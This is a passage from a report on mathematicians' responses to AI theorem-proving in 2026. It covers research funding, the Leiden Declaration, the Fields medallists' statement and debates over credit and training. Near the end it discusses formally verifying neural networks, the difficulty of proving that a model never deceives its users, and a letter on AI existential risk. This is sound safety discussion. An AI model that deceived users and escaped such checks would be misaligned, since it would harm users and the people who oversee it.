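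So Kratsios doesn't argue that AI makes mathematicians unnecessary, but Harris and Ochigame still have a point, because his example is easy to misuse. People had proved that theorem more than a century earlier, and the start-up's AI only had to put the proof into code. A politician who reads in a report about relying less on universities that AI did in three weeks what 20 people couldn't do in 18 months may well conclude that the country needs fewer mathematicians.

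### What has happened to the money

Along with the report, Kratsios and the White House budget director sent government agencies a memo on their research budgets for 2028. It lists mathematics as a priority, but the areas it names are mostly applied or close to computing, such as optimisation, statistics and cryptography. Number theory and geometry aren't excluded, but they aren't on the list either, so someone applying for a grant in pure mathematics would get little encouragement from the memo.

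On 22 July, Kratsios said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The same day, he announced that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The programme chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, and some of the money went to university researchers, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. The agencies must have made most of these choices before the report came out, so they reflect the same policy and didn't result from the report.

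The NSF has followed the report more directly. On 17 August it opened over $1.5 billion of funding for basic research across its fields, and awards can last five years or more. In September the agency's acting head explained its new direction in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), which describes universities as "indispensable" and calls for new kinds of institution to complement them. In October the NSF announced an office to run experiments on how it reviews and funds research. None of these decisions cuts funding for mathematics on the grounds that AI can do the work.

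Private money has also started to arrive. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians navigate the rise of AI. That is a useful sum in a field that needs little equipment, but OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

Congress's deadline for the 2027 budget is 11 December. According to FYI, the news service where McKenzie reports on science policy, senators, unlike the House of Representatives, have proposed a modest increase for the NSF. Research grants support many American doctoral students, so the budget could affect the number of doctoral places next year regardless of how AI develops.

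## What did mathematicians propose to do?

Mathematicians have little say over the federal budget, but they can change the rules of their own profession and pressure AI companies. The Leiden Declaration of 2 June 2026 was the first big attempt to do both. Two of Williams's interviewees, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, were among its 16 authors.

### The Leiden Declaration

The idea came out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 researchers from ten countries discussed how new technology was affecting mathematical research, according to the press release in Silicon Reckoner (2026), Harris's newsletter. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the authors, told Scientific American that technology companies often keep key details of their work private. For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition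 problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, 13 days before the declaration, added to these worries. Ochigame complained that outsiders couldn't use the model and that OpenAI hadn't properly credited related ideas or said enough about its methods and the resources it used.

In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, the authors list five values they want to preserve and a threat to each:

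| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a result is true | AI produces convincing arguments with errors that are hard to spot, and overloads the people who check them |
| Named people take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness | Models use published work without citing it, and companies train some of them on work they had no right to use |
| Anyone can in principle check an argument without secret knowledge or special equipment | Employers and funders start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which hurts researchers who can't or won't use it |
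| Mathematicians judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases before experts can assess them, and play down what people contributed |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up understanding and judgement | Research drifts towards questions that suit AI and the companies that sell it |

They recommend eleven things to individual mathematicians, including saying how they used AI, tracing the work behind a result, treating only people as authors, and withdrawing from harmful work if necessary. They want societies and journals to defend peer review and oppose training AI on papers without their authors' consent, and organisations to provide legal help for mathematicians who negotiate with companies. They ask governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public alternatives to commercial systems, and they ask companies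 to meet the standards expected of academic researchers.

The Leiden Declaration does not call for a ban on AI, which helps explain why people with very different habits support it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, thinks about his mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-written text. Jeremy Avigad, who has spent much of his career on computer-checked proof, calls the declaration a helpful framework for deciding "how, when, and whether" to use the technology. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, which has over 4,400 signatories, according to its *Signatories* page.

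Not all of them are satisfied with it. Mathis Duguin of EPFL, a Swiss university, signed but commented that people too readily accept AI as a research assistant. He worries that mathematicians who can get instant answers from an endlessly patient AI will stop having slow, awkward conversations with each other.

Williams considers the declaration a starting point because it doesn't describe what a changed profession would look like. The criticism is fair, since someone who follows every recommendation will be more honest about using AI but still won't know what a doctorate should consist of when AI can solve the thesis problem.

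### Why Gowers didn't sign

Timothy Gowers attended the workshop but didn't sign the declaration. In the July post where he worried that people might forget mathematics, he says he is glad the declaration exists and agrees with most of it. But he is unsure about several of its confident claims, especially that credit and responsibility must always belong to people.

He imagines an AI that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there and translates its solutions into a form that a computer can check. There would be no serious doubt about the results, and "nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for". He asks whether mathematicians should call such results undesirable. He suggests that people might get used to theorems that don't belong to anyone, just as they accept that stars aren't named after astronomers. The unit distance result is already close to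 this. Nobody credits it to a person, and Gowers thinks nobody should. OpenAI took the same view of its ten August results.

Gowers is convincing about credit but less so about responsibility, because a checked proof can still prove the wrong thing. In Lean's shared library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero. This convention is convenient and harmless to people who know about it, but it lets you prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, though no number does in ordinary mathematics. If an AI published a theorem that depended on a misunderstanding like this, someone would have to correct it and warn anyone who had relied on it. OpenAI accepted that duty for its August results, even though it named no human author.

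Gowers also doubts the recommendation about training data. Mathematicians now share almost everything online before a journal publishes it, so a publishing agreement that kept papers out of training data would protect very little. They are usually delighted when another person learns from their papers, so he thinks they need a reason to object when a machine does. The obvious reason is that they don't want machines to become so good at mathematics. He also doesn't want to defend the present journal system, and would see a benefit if a flood of AI papers made it unsustainable.

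Harris replied in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*. He compares the declaration's foundations to Aristotle's ethics, which start from an idea of the highest human good, and says there is nothing "rational" about choosing such a foundation. He regards mathematics without mathematicians as a political vision too, and says people in the technology industry often share it. By his account, Gowers has been describing a version of that future since 1999 because he thinks it very likely, not because he likes it. The two are partly answering different questions, since Gowers is asking which values can survive and Harris is asking which are worth fighting for. Someone could therefore think a value is likely to lose and still sign a declaration defending it.

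The declaration expressed a fear that companies would steer research towards whatever AI does well. Gowers's most reassuring point was that mathematicians had a lot of power here, because when they said that a model could do one thing but not another, the companies felt challenged to do the other. That is no longer reassuring, because less than seven weeks later 25 Fields medallists complained about companies racing to solve the problems that mathematicians care about most.

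### The Fields medallists' statement

They published their statement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The others include Scholze, Martin Hairer, Maryna Viazovska and Yu Deng, the only 2026 winner on the list. Deng may still be as optimistic as he was in July, since the statement accepts that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding.

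The medallists object to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They compare famous problems to lighthouses. In the past, anyone who solved one almost certainly had a new insight, which then slowly made its way into textbooks, as Tao described in his lecture. A company can show what its model can do without waiting for that to happen. The medallists complain that companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or references to earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

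They are much less clear about what they want anyone to do. They say that mathematicians, companies and society must address these issues urgently, but don't ask companies to delay announcements, leave certain problems alone or give outsiders access to their models. Tao acknowledges that the statement came out of a week of discussion, with no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden authors had.

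It still drew support much faster than the Leiden Declaration. Over 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists' fame and the timing must have helped.

Tao had changed his own tone considerably. In late May, OpenAI released a video in which he praised its products' potential for research. Soon afterwards, The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quoted Harris as saying that the main AI companies were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. By September, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Tao was calling the video "that infamous advertisement". He wrote that companies were increasingly racing to build powerful, autonomous AI "regardless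 of their actual value to society".

### Replies to the medallists

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, sympathised with the medallists' values but was "completely dissatisfied" with their statement. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the companies of course have different aims, because they are giant corporations with commercial objectives. He thinks complaining about this makes mathematicians look naive. He agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for results. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being extremely efficient at producing what it rewards. He thinks the 25 Fields medallists wasted a great opportunity to push for different rewards.

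Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the objections "will not age well". He compares famous problems to finding longitude, which took enormous effort until technology made it easy, and nobody regrets having GPS. He says that if machines with enough computing power can solve the most celebrated problems, those problems weren't as hard as we thought. But sailors needed longitude to avoid running aground, and GPS gives their position at least as well as the old methods did. The medallists are saying that mathematicians wanted more from these problems than the answers alone.

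*The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026) offers a closer comparison. As a student in the 1980s, the economist Joshua Gans would go to the library for one book and sometimes find a more interesting one beside it. Online searching ended this kind of discovery, and he hasn't been inside a library for decades. People lose something valuable when a tool takes them straight to the answer, but they may still prefer the tool.

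Gowers didn't sign this statement either, though he agrees that mathematics is in crisis. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) gives a childhood example of what people learn from problems they can't solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant row, in which every number is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. This got him no closer to proving the theorem, but it helped him understand the topic much better when a teacher explained it years later.

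Gowers mainly objects to the medallists calling problem-solving only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Some mathematicians do want understanding most and see problems as a way to get it, but others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that. He doesn't want to tell them their temperament is wrong, and he worries about the profession becoming bitterly divided. Tsimerman didn't sign either, and Gowers says his own attitude is very similar to one Tsimerman had described on Twitter.

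If most mathematicians really cared only about understanding, an AI that solved every problem and explained the solutions well would be entirely good news for them. But people like Gowers would still have lost what they enjoy most.

### Rewarding different work

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, thinks mathematicians should spend less effort on criticising companies. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Calegari (2026) argues that they have much more control over how they hire, publish and train students. He also rejects the feeling that AI is hollowing out the subject. OpenAI's October release made barely any progress on the main questions of the Langlands programme, a vast network of conjectures that connects number theory to other fields. Even if it had answered them all, he writes, saying it had "solved number theory"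 would be like saying the periodic table solved chemistry.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, makes a more specific proposal in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants mathematicians to define what counts as a "motivated explanation" and give new, compelling ones the sort of academic credit they have given new proofs. Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample would be a natural candidate for such credit. Sanderson adds that if outsiders think proof machines make mathematicians obsolete, it is up to mathematicians to show what else they contribute.

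This addresses Doğan's complaint better than either public statement. It also begins to describe the changed profession that Williams found missing from the Leiden Declaration, as do Tao's rules for publishing and the plans of Etingof and Gerovitch for hiring and training. But committees would find explanations harder to compare than proofs, because readers with different backgrounds need different explanations. AI may also learn to write explanations, as Gowers fears it will learn to write textbooks.

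### Tsimerman's alternative

Jacob Tsimerman joined OpenAI's safety team and has urged other mathematicians to work on AI safety too. If AI will surpass people at all mathematics, whether anyone can keep such systems under control matters much more than how journals assign credit.

In a Time essay of 30 November, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argues that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of AI in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Engineers can read every number inside a language model, but they usually can't explain why it gives a particular answer or predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. They mostly have to test it, and no set of tests covers every input.

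A theorem can sometimes cover every possible input. For example, suppose a toy network receives two readings, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit calculates x − y and another calculates y − x, but each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network then adds the two outputs. Testing a million pairs of readings would leave others unchecked, but a short argument shows that the total is never more than 1 for any pair. At most one unit can give a positive output, and neither output can be more than 1.

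This gets much harder with more units. Adding up the largest possible output of each unit in the toy network gives 2 instead of 1, and in a network with many layers, such overestimates can build up until they are useless. You could instead check every combination of units being on or off, but each extra unit can double the number of combinations, so 30 units can give about a billion. Large models have vastly more units than that, so mathematicians would need to find much better methods.

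They would also need to say exactly what they want to prove. "The total never exceeds 1" is easy to write as mathematics, but nobody has a satisfactory formula for "the model never deceives its users". So for now, mathematicians are more likely to help with narrower questions, such as whether a test could miss a certain kind of fault.

Like Tsimerman, other mathematicians worry about AI's effects beyond mathematics. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that people often dismiss such warnings as hype from AI companies, whereas mathematicians can see the progress independently. They are well placed to judge how fast AI has improved at mathematics, which gives them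 good reason to take the question of whether it will endanger humanity seriously, though it doesn't make them experts on that question.

### Working inside an AI company

The letter's organisers valued independence enough to exclude Tao, who supports the letter but has worked with the AI industry. Tsimerman has a much closer connection to the industry because he now works for OpenAI, and some people will discount whatever he says about the company's safety for that reason. Gowers evidently expects suspicion for weaker ties, since he takes care to say that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him.

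Secrecy is a more practical problem. If a company employee proves that a safety method works but the company keeps the details private, outsiders have to take its word for it. This conflicts with the Leiden principle that nobody should need secret knowledge to check an argument. A company can also use a famous mathematician's name to reassure customers and investors, whether or not it follows that person's advice. Tao, for example, came to regret one video.

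Some safety work, however, can only happen inside AI companies. Somebody has to study a company's newest systems before it releases them, and employees have a better chance of changing how the company trains them. These are good reasons for some mathematicians to join, especially if they can publish what they find. They are much weaker reasons to join for those working on general theory, such as better ways of proving what a network can't do, because a university researcher can work on that with smaller models.

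### What anyone has adopted

Mathematicians have agreed on principles much faster than they have changed any rules. The International Mathematical Union's endorsement is the Leiden Declaration's biggest success, but it doesn't oblige any journal or university to do anything. The Union's publishing committee, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics have also produced related material. A group of concerned mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics in the week of the medallists' statement, having planned it since before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, an early supporter, told Howlett that the current relationship between mathematics and AI companies is "both harmful and short-sighted".

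*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) is a draft national vision for the Netherlands, written for discussion at a workshop on 4 December. Brune and van Erven want people to remain responsible for understanding results, judging their value and vouching for their correctness. This is close to the Leiden position that Gowers questioned.

Journals seem to be relying on the informal consensus that Baker sees among editors. Some authors, including Castillo-Ramirez's group, already disclose which AI models they used. The Leiden authors recommend this, though the group may have done it regardless of the recommendation.

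AI companies that publish their proofs in Lean meet the Leiden standard for checking better than most human authors. They have done much less about attribution and clear writing. OpenAI released its October collection less than four weeks after the medallists complained about rushed announcements. Calegari found some tremendous ideas in the papers, but he calls them "atrociously written", says they violate mathematicians' expectations about credit, and notes that some are wrong. The Riemann proof in November came with no readable paper.
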